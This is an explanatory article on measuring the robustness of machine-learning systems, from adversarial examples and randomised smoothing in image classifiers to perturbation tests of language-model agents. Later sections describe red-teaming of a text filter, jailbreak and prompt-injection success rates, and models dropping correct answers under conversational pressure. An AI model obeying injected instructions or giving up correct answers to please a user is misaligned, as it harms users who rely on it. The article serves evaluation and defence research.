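*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same models first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under L∞ attacks in June 2026. For comparison, an undefended CIFAR-10 model has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Progress has been slow lately. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was already 65.87% in late 2020, and the current leader dates from 2024.

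To limit gradient masking, RobustBench accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and don't run an optimisation procedure for each input. Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks and aim to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model.

This policy probably explains why *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and the RobustBench table disagree about the most robust model on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the RobustBench table ranks it second, with 73.10%. The lower figure may come from a stronger attack.

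Small differences in rank mean little. On ImageNet, the leader is 0.12 percentage points ahead of the next model. That is a difference of six images, since the test uses 5,000, according to *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for robust vision models (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Many entries are also closely related. Of the 24 top ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), seven consisted of two networks, their smaller variants and models built from them.

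Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robust accuracy. The RobustBench table and Mao and colleagues report results at the same ImageNet perturbation budget for three networks that share the Swin-B architecture and differ mainly in their training. Their clean accuracies are 74.66%, 75.05% and 76.16%, but their robust accuracies are 38.30%, 47.42% and 56.16%.

Making a model robust usually lowers its clean accuracy, which the survival rate doesn't measure. Bunzel compared the 186 defended models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. Where a figure for an undefended model of exactly the same design was available, the defended models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the L∞ budget, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 at the L2 budget, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Part of the loss may come from other differences in training, since the undefended figures came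 from separate projects.

### Why different budgets aren't comparable

If the type of budget stays the same, true survival can only fall as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four budgets. For one network design trained on ten-step PGD attacks, accuracy fell from 46.95% to 33.30%, 22.29% and 11.48% as the budget grew. Without the budgets, a reader might mistake the first and last figures for results from a good method and a bad one.

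No fixed conversion would solve this, because models lose accuracy at different rates. On CIFAR-100, the same method fell from 23.78% at the smallest budget to 4.13% at the largest, while N-FGSM, a training method that needs less compute, fell from 22.68% to 0.00%. The CIFAR-10 curves that Risse and colleagues plotted even crossed.

L∞ and L2 budgets are even harder to compare, because each allows changes that the other forbids. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. But the L2 budget lets an attacker change one value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit. The leading L2 model's survival rate of 88.9% therefore doesn't mean it is more robust than the leading L∞ model, which has a rate of 78.7%.

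Robust accuracies are also hard to compare across datasets. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 is half the CIFAR-10 budget per value, but an ImageNet picture at the usual size has 49 times as many values, and the classifier has to distinguish 1,000 categories instead of 10. A useful report gives the dataset, norm, budget and attack together with the clean and robust accuracies.

### Are small pixel changes realistic?

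Critics object that few attackers would limit themselves to tiny changes in pixel values. Someone who wants to get past a content filter can crop a picture, rotate it, add a sticker or use a different picture. Many attackers can't edit the pixels because they control only the object in front of the camera. Pixel norms also don't apply to malware, where the attacker can change a program in any way that keeps it working.

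Researchers usually defend testing with small changes as a minimum requirement. Within the usual size limits, a photograph of a dog almost always remains recognisable as a dog, so a wrong answer is clearly the model's mistake. An attacker who can also make larger changes can only lower the survival rate. The strict limit also lets researchers compare defences under the same rules and makes proofs possible. Croce and colleagues add that training against such changes has other uses, such as making models robust to unfamiliar perturbations and adapting them to new tasks. Costa and colleagues cite experiments in which some of these attacks also worked in the physical world.

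This is a good defence of the test as a research tool and as a way to reject weak models. But the result doesn't estimate how a system would do against real attackers, who may use changes that the budget excludes. Talluri cites a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. A company that expects stickers or rotated images should include them in its threat model and search for the most damaging ones, even if the model did well at 8/255.

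## Why can a system survive noise and still fail against an adversary?

Random noise consists of thousands of small changes whose effects mostly cancel out. An attacker can make changes of the same size that all push the system towards a wrong answer. This difference in effect usually grows with the number of values in the input.

### A classifier with 3,072 inputs

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

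score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

Suppose it answers "dog" when the score is above zero and "cat" when it is below. The input is a small photograph with 3,072 colour values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. One photograph of a dog scores 0.5, and an attacker may change each of its colour values by up to 8/255.

The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, so that each change reduces the score:

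3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96

The score falls from 0.5 to −0.46, and the answer becomes "cat". The attacker didn't need the whole budget, because changes of slightly more than 4/255 would have been enough.

Now suppose a tester tosses a coin for each value and raises or lowers it by 8/255. About half the changes increase the score and half reduce it, so the typical net change (the standard deviation) is much smaller:

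√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.017

That is about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) less than the attacker achieved. The score usually stays between 0.48 and 0.52. Fewer than one in 10¹⁷⁹ random patterns would change the answer, so no practical test with random noise would find a failure. Yet the random and adversarial changes to the input are equally large in both the L∞ and L2 norms.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed this as the reason adversarial examples exist. Earlier explanations had blamed the non-linear behaviour of neural networks, but the calculation shows that a very simple model has the same weakness if it has enough inputs. The effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random ones grows only with its square root. The ratio of the two effects would be about 3 for a table with ten columns and 388 for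 an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values. Weights of different sizes narrow the gap somewhat. If the 3,072 weights followed a bell curve, the ratio would be about 44 instead of 55.

The new answer counts as an error only if the picture still shows a dog. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) works out when it does, assuming the true rule for telling dogs from cats is also linear. Adversarial examples exist if the input is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one. They also exist if the two boundaries run in very different directions, even if the classifier's boundary is farther away.

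### Faint patterns that help on clean inputs

A classifier can survive noise and still fail against an adversary because it relies on many faint signals at once, and training can reward it for doing so. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell pictures of vertical stripes from horizontal ones. The pictures with vertical stripes are also very slightly too bright, and the others are slightly too dark. A linear classifier can ignore the stripes and get every picture right from the brightness alone.

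Suppose each picture has 3,072 values and the brightness shift is 0.01 in either direction. A classifier that adds up all the values gets a total about 30.7 above or below the midpoint. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the shift, typically changes this total by only 5.5, so the classifier hardly ever fails. But if an attacker darkens every value by just over 0.01, a change nobody would notice, the classifier gets every vertical stripe wrong.

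Medical images contain faint patterns of this kind. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested for them like this:

1. They trained a network on ordinary medical images.
2. They altered each training image it got right by at most 4/255 per value, so that the network gave a randomly chosen label instead.
3. They replaced the correct label with that random one. To a specialist, the new collection would look like normal images with the wrong labels.
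4. They trained a second network on this collection and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The second network could only have learned from the faint patterns, because nothing else in the images matched their labels. It scored 59% on tissue slides, where guessing would get 11%, and 82% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would get 50%. (These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category.) The patterns therefore carry information about the diagnosis, and a developer who trains a network to ignore them should expect to lose some accuracy on unperturbed images.

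### From a noise error rate to a distance

For a linear classifier, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines exactly how far away the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this formula:

distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function (the probit). Only the part of the noise that points straight at the classifier's boundary can move a picture across it. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. If 1% of the copies cross the boundary, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the original picture, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the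 mean.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is therefore at an L2 distance of 0.23. In a picture with 3,072 values, the noise has a typical L2 size of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The classifier survives 99% of random changes of that size but fails against a chosen change about 24 times smaller. With only three input values, the typical noise size would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

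The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is five standard deviations when σ is 0.1. The formula implies that a linear classifier is safe within that budget only if it misclassifies fewer than about 3 in 10 million noisy copies of an image. To show this, a tester would need to run about 10 million noisy copies of a single photograph without an error, by the rule of thumb for tests with no failures.

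Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each photograph, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most photographs were close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line, and its nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts from its performance under noise.

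The predictions match the attack results less closely for individual photographs. For one CIFAR-10 picture, Ford and colleagues report a prediction of 0.081, but the attack found an error at 0.159. (The error rate they report for this picture, 0.21% at σ = 0.04, would give a prediction of 0.115.) For an ImageNet picture of a panda, the prediction was 0.246 and the attack found an error at 0.189. A different attack on the panda, which could aim for any wrong answer, found one at 0.024. The formula gives a good estimate of the scale of the distance but doesn't guarantee that a particular photograph is safe.

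*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the paper describes a way to find every piece along a straight line between two inputs. If networks were linear around each photograph, the photograph and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. Instead they lay on different pieces, and there were significantly more pieces in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This rules out the strict claim that networks are linear between the two images, but many small changes could still add up, because the slope could stay similar from one piece to the next. Ford and colleagues' distances suggest that it often does.

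They use a theorem about Gaussian distributions to show that, for any classifier, linear or not, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate μ of 1%, that distance is 0.23. A linear boundary gives the largest possible median distance at a given error rate. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, so the clean photograph could be further from an error.

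### Turning noise into a guarantee

A developer can also use survival under noise to build a classifier with proven robustness. The method is randomised smoothing, the vote among noisy copies mentioned earlier, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it with Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier is an ordinary classifier plus this vote. If the ordinary classifier gives the winning answer with probability p, which must be above 50%, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within this L2 distance:

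guaranteed radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.58. This is the same calculation as Ford and colleagues', used for a different purpose. Cohen and colleagues asked which ordinary classifier would lose votes fastest as an attacker moves the picture, and proved that it is a linear one whose boundary directly faces the attack. Even for that classifier, the share of votes for the original answer falls only gradually:

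| Size of the attacker's change | Lowest possible share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.25 | 90.8% |
| 0.50 | 62.8% |
| 0.58 | 50.0% |

Any other classifier that starts with 99% of the votes keeps at least this many, so its majority can't change before the attacker reaches 0.58.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The ordinary classifier may still misclassify the clean photograph, or a version that an attacker has changed by 0.01, even if it classifies most of the noisy copies correctly. A company that runs the ordinary classifier once per photograph therefore can't claim the guaranteed radius for its product.

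Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious lower limit, with a 0.1% chance of error. This puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the largest radius they can certify at σ = 0.25 is about 0.95. More noise raises the ceiling but makes the pictures harder to recognise. These are their results on 500 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 that they had trained on noisy pictures:

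| Guaranteed radius | Noise (σ) | Clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Accuracy with a guarantee | Guaranteed survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 65% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 33% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 27% |

The survival rates are lower limits, unlike those from attacks, and they apply only to small changes. An L2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values by 4 steps, the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, the change has an L2 size of about 6.1, which is larger than any radius in the table.

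Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Classifying a picture without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100. The classifier abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force it to abstain, without making it give a wrong answer, by altering a picture until the vote is nearly tied. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model.

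In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) counts randomised smoothing as a worst-case method, even though it uses random noise, because it gives a distance within which no attack works. Zhao considers average-case measures more practical for systems that nobody is attacking.

### Trying again

An attacker who knows nothing about the model can exploit a small failure rate by trying many random changes. If an input survives each independent try with probability s, its chance of surviving n tries is sⁿ. With 99% survival per try, 36.6% of inputs survive 100 tries.

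| Survival per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

For 99% of inputs to survive 1,000 tries, the system can fail on at most about one try in 100,000. Limiting the number of attempts is often easier than improving the model that much.

A survival rate of 99% could mean that every photograph has an independent 1% chance of failing on each try, or that 1% of photographs always fail and the rest never do. In the first case, 36.6% of photographs would survive all 100 tries, compared with 99% in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing many noisy copies of each photograph rather than one.

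Repeatedly trying random noise works only if random changes sometimes cause errors. In the linear example, fewer than one pattern in 10¹⁷⁹ causes an error, so an attacker has practically no chance of success with random noise, but one who knows the signs of the weights can succeed at the first attempt. An attacker can also search only a small random set of directions, the "semi-random" noise mentioned earlier. Fawzi and colleagues report that the change needed is then roughly √(d/m) times the worst-case change, where d is the number of inputs and m the number of directions. Searching 1% of the directions therefore requires a change about ten times as large as the worst-case one, compared with 55 times for a single random direction in a picture with 3,072 values.

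### Do the kinds of robustness improve together?

The formula suggests that training on either attacks or Gaussian noise should improve robustness to the other. Ford and colleagues found both effects on CIFAR-10, though noise training helped less against attacks than adversarial training did. Zhao is more pessimistic, citing work in which training on random perturbations greatly improved survival under such perturbations but brought little or no adversarial robustness.

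These findings may be compatible. If noise training doubles the noise level at which a linear classifier has a 1% error rate, from σ = 0.1 to 0.2, the distance to the nearest error also doubles, from 0.23 to 0.47. An attack with a budget of 0.5 still succeeds, so robust accuracy at that budget doesn't change.

The link is weaker for other corruptions. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better than an ordinary one on noise and blur, but at the most severe contrast setting it was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for the ordinary network. Noise training had a similar side effect on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. The gain under noise was also fragile. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the network was 57% accurate when the program supplied the noisy images directly, but 10%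 accurate on the benchmark's published files, which contain the same noise with light JPEG compression.

Handwritten digits provide a clearer counterexample. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, tested four published defences against adversarial attacks on 15 corruptions of digits. All of them did worse on average than an ordinary network. These are the accuracies for three of the defences:

| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Capsule network | ABS, a generative model |
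|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 85.5% | 97.1% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 98.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 16.3% | 52.1% |
| Edges only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 78.5% | 62.8% |
| Average of all 15 | 91.2% | 80.1% | 77.6% | 82.5% |

The adversarially trained network resisted small changes by treating every pixel below about 0.5 as black and every pixel above it as white. This works because almost every pixel in these pictures is close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). An attacker limited to small changes can't push a black pixel past 0.5, but brightening the whole picture can. Ford and colleagues found that this network was an exception to their formula, because it had become more robust to small changes without improving under noise.

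They recommend checking whether a new defence also improves accuracy under Gaussian noise. Several defences that had only obstructed the attacker's search, including JPEG compression and random resizing, failed this test. A claim of adversarial robustness is therefore suspect if the defence doesn't help with noise, but the digit network shows that such a defence could still be robust within its stated budget.

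Mouton and colleagues' results are more favourable to adversarial training. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on five collections of medical images, using clean images, a set of artificial corruptions, and AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Balanced accuracy on two of the collections was:

| Images and training | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
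| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images in four of the five collections, all except the pneumonia X-rays. The ordinary networks were trained only on unaltered images, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that adding corrupted images to that training might have narrowed the gap. They also used small images and didn't test images from new hospitals. Their results show that adversarial training can help with both kinds of change, but not that it is the best way to prepare a network for blur or poor contrast.

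Robustness to natural disturbances and robustness to adversarial inputs can improve together across models but still rank individual predictions differently. Scher and Trügler compared the distance to the nearest adversarial example with the chance that a natural disturbance would change the answer. They tested a small set of flower measurements, a set of radar signals and a model that predicts fog at Graz airport. The two measures gave partly different rankings, because the distance to the nearest adversarial example describes only one direction of change in the input.

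Suppose a model predicts fog only if humidity and cloud cover both exceed their thresholds. On Monday both are one unit above. On Tuesday humidity is one unit above, but cloud cover is far above. The smallest change that flips the prediction is one unit on both days. If each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction survives 84% of the time on Tuesday but only 71% of the time on Monday, when either measurement can fall below its threshold.

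The size of the measurement errors also matters. If the humidity sensor's standard deviation were 0.5 on Tuesday, the prediction would survive 98% of the time, even though the nearest input that changes the prediction would be just as close. Scher and Trügler's simulations, described earlier, account for this. However, they need too many samples to work well for inputs with many values, such as photographs, and they require knowing what the disturbances look like.

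### A text filter with very few ordinary failures

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research measured random and adversarial failures on the same system. They built a filter for a program that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The filter is supposed to reject any continuation in which a character gets injured, and a failure is an injury that it lets through.

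They first tested the filter on 100,033 ordinary samples, of which 2,447 contained injuries. It missed two of those. Because the team had set it to be very cautious, it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless samples. It let through roughly 72,700 samples in all, about 0.003% of which contained injuries. With only two failures, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

They then paid contractors to write stories containing injuries that the filter would miss. The contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. They found a failure every 13 minutes on average. One of the worst was a story that mentioned a character's hand and then added "It's your only one!", which implies an injury without naming it.

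At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone reading random outputs would have to get through more than 30,000 to find one failure. Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes, but the team has conceded that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because people trying to cause failures will find them much faster than random sampling even without special tools. Contractors without the tool took 20 minutes, so most of the advantage came from searching deliberately, and the tool cut the search time by about a third. The contractors could also write any continuation they liked, including ones that the story program would hardly ever produce.

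The team next trained the filter on the failures that people had found, along with reworded copies. Finding a new failure then took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without, about twice as long as before. The new failures also seemed somewhat less serious, though this was one researcher's judgement of ten examples per filter. In the random test of 100,033 ordinary samples, the retrained filter missed two injuries, the same number as before retraining, so the test did not show that the filter had become harder to attack.

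## How do the five kinds apply to language models and agents?

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, takes text as input and writes text in reply. All five kinds of perturbation apply to language models and to the agents built on them. Agents take in information from more sources, including written procedures, earlier conversations and the results of their own tool calls.

| Kind | Example for a language model | Example for an agent |
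|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random typing errors, or a randomly chosen rewording | Irrelevant remarks in the user's request |
| Corruption | A garbled document, or a program with misleading comments | A tool with a false description |
| Missing data | A question that lacks a necessary figure | A tool call that fails or returns nothing |
| Distribution shift | Questions on an unfamiliar subject | Tasks in unfamiliar software |
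| Adversarial input | A message written to get a forbidden answer | A web page with hidden instructions for the agent |

Text has no equivalent of a slight change in brightness, because even the smallest edit changes a whole character. This makes noise and corruption hard to distinguish. Typing errors are closer to noise if a program adds them at random, and closer to corruption if it imitates the mistakes people make on a keyboard.

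Distribution shift is the hardest of the five to test because testers often can't tell which tasks are unfamiliar to a language model. Vision models trained on web pictures present the same problem.

### What counts as surviving

A model survives a perturbed maths question if it still gives the correct answer, while an agent usually survives if it completes the task. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) checks the state of the system after the agent has finished. If the task was to book the cheapest flight for Bob, the test checks for a confirmed reservation on that flight in Bob's name, whatever steps the agent took.

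In a safety test, surviving means keeping a rule, such as not revealing private data. This can conflict with completing the task, for example if an agent stops working when it reads a malicious email. A model that refuses every request would survive every attack. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that developers of defences also report over-refusal, which is how often a model turns down harmless requests, such as a question about how to pop a balloon.

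### Why one run isn't enough

Agents' results vary from run to run because language models normally pick each piece of text at random from a set of likely candidates. Gupta measures this variation with a score from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench:

passᵏ = probability that all k runs of a task succeed

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it will succeed twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row 43% of the time. Robustness to attacks can be measured the same way, as the share of attacks that a model withstands k times in a row.

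Testers can make a model's output repeatable by having it always choose the most likely next piece of text. Beyer and colleagues found that most research on attacks does this. It saves money, but people seldom use chatbots this way. A harmful reply that appears once in 50 runs may never appear in the test.

### Clutter, missing questions and misleading comments

In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems. In one problem, a man buys, repairs and sells a house, and the added sentence gives the distance he runs in each sprint. The five severity levels ranged from adding one sentence to adding twice as many as the original problem had.

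Sentences without numbers did little harm at first, but those with numbers did more, especially to small models. At the highest severity, OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.4% to 93.9%, while Google's small Gemma-2-2b fell from 63.5% to 12.0%.

Sun and colleagues also deleted the question from each problem and left only the facts. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of memorised solutions. That is plausible, but a person who reads about the cost of a house, the cost of repairs and the rise in value might also guess that the question is about profit. Either way, a high survival rate is undesirable here, because the model should ask what the question is.

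Programs make good test material because a tester can run them to confirm that the correct answer hasn't changed. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, showed short programs to 17 language models and asked what each program would output. The 1,279 questions came from two existing collections, one written by a language model and one by people. Lam and colleagues altered the programs without changing what they compute:

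| Change to the program | Average drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Meaningless names for functions and variables | 4.6 |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout way | 1.6 |
| Extra code that has no effect | 6.5 |
| All three of these changes | 14.0 |
| Misleading comments | 13.5 |
| Misleading printed messages | 13.3 |
| A plausible but wrong hint about the answer | 11.1 |

Comments have no effect on what a program does, yet they hurt performance about as much as all the structural changes together. Telling the models to ignore comments hardly helped when they had to answer immediately. Step-by-step reasoning helped more, cutting the average relative loss from 25% to 15% for the combined structural changes and from 20% to 6% for wrong hints.

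More reasoning did not always make models more robust. On the programs written by people, o3-mini at its highest effort setting got every original question right but lost 28 points when the program contained a wrong hint, compared with a loss of 20 points at its lowest setting. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, lost less than one point. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

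GPT-4o wrote the misleading comments and hints, but nobody searched for ones that would fool a particular model. The comments and hints are therefore corruptions, and the drops are average-case results.

When Lam and colleagues also reversed the task, giving models the output and asking for an input that would produce it, misleading comments slightly raised average accuracy. Several inputs can produce the same output, and the comments seem to have pushed models towards shortcuts that happened to work. A tester who saw only the score might mistake this for robustness.

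### Agents with faulty tools and instructions

Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Light rewording used synonyms, other date formats and a different order of requirements. Medium rewording added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with medium rewording, which is about 91% of the original rate.

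The test also made tools fail, for example by timing out, returning only part of the data or refusing further requests for a while. At the medium setting, each tool call had a 17.5% chance of a fault. As with missing fields in a table, longer tasks are more likely to be affected. An agent that makes two calls has a 32% chance of at least one fault, and one that makes five has a 62% chance.

Gupta draws some conclusions that the data can't support. One is that temporary limits on requests do the most harm. Agents completed 93.75% of runs with only that fault and 96.25% with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs out of 80. Another is that ReAct, a simple agent design, is more robust than Reflexion, which also makes the agent reflect on its failures. Under medium rewording, the difference was three runs out of 80, and those runs covered only 20 tasks.

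*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models with a more systematic set of changes. Each change removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or replaced correct information with something false. These three types of change correspond roughly to missing data, noise and corruption. Each type was applied to the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work and the description of the tools, giving 12 combinations.

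The tasks came from two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and legal work, and Toolathlon covers long tasks in ordinary software. Each model attempted 25 tasks from each benchmark in their original form and 12 altered forms of every task. These are the scores for six of the models:

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, perturbed |
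|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

On average, the models lost 21.8% of their clean score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, so its scores are averages, not shares of completed tasks. Toolathlon counts only complete successes, so a survival rate can be calculated for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It completed 7 of the 25 clean tasks. Those 7 tasks had 84 altered versions, and the model failed on 20 of them, for a survival rate of about 76%.

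The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents but was in the middle on Toolathlon. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change, although the agent could still succeed by asking a simulated user for what was missing. On APEX-Agents, the changes were closer in how much damage they did, with false procedures doing slightly more than the rest. A company that wants to know how an agent will cope with the company's software should test it on that software.

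Each model attempted each task once, which matters most where clean scores are low. Qwen3.8-Max completed 3 of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, and its relative loss was 41%. If it had completed only two, the same perturbed score would have given a loss of 11%. Repeating the clean runs would make the estimates more reliable and add little computation, since there are 12 times as many perturbed runs.

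Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the clean task and failed the altered one. In 27 of them the model never said that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its input. The most common mistake was to accept a false value and keep using it until the end of the task. Some of the 30 runs may have failed by chance, and the sample contains no successes, so it can't show whether voicing doubt helps.

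In a separate analysis of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. Xu and colleagues suggest that a missing tool causes an obvious error, whereas a tool with a false description still runs. The groups had only 19 to 23 cases each, so the gap between 21 and 5 points is about three cases. The model's successful runs also used 73% more text on average under perturbation, mostly because a few were very long.

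### Conversations that end in a wrong answer

A model can also answer correctly at first and then switch to a wrong answer under pressure. *Time-To-Inconsistency* applies survival analysis to this, measuring time in conversation turns and using data from nine models and 700 academic questions. The analysis keeps only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, as a survival rate requires. Up to eight follow-up messages then press the model to change its answer, and the conversation fails at the first wrong answer.

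Of the 140 conversations in the final test, 88 failed and 52 lasted all eight turns, a survival rate of 37%. A constant failure rate of about 12% per turn would give the same survival rate. The follow-ups came from fixed templates that didn't adapt to the model, so a persistent person might cause more failures.

A sudden change of content from one message to the next was associated with a much higher risk of failure. The study also makes the more surprising claim that gradual change, added up over the whole conversation, protects the model. A simpler explanation is that change can add up only while a conversation continues, so the longest conversations will tend to have the most of it. The claim also fits badly with the study's finding that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change typically failed after about four turns, while low-risk conversations lasted about eight.

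The fitted model may still be useful as an alarm. It warned of failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and gave a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't. Nobody has yet tested whether acting on the warnings would prevent failures.

### Attacks and the number of attempts

Adversarial text takes two main forms. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Developers now publish success rates for these attacks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

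These rates mean little without the number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. VentureBeat gives figures from the system card for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5. The last column below uses the formula for repeated tries to show what the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent:

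| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within more attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

(The tests differ, so the table doesn't show how much each model improved on the one before, except for the last two.)

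The measured rates are all below those expected if attempts were independent, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. A tester therefore has to measure the risk from 100 attempts instead of calculating it from the result of one.

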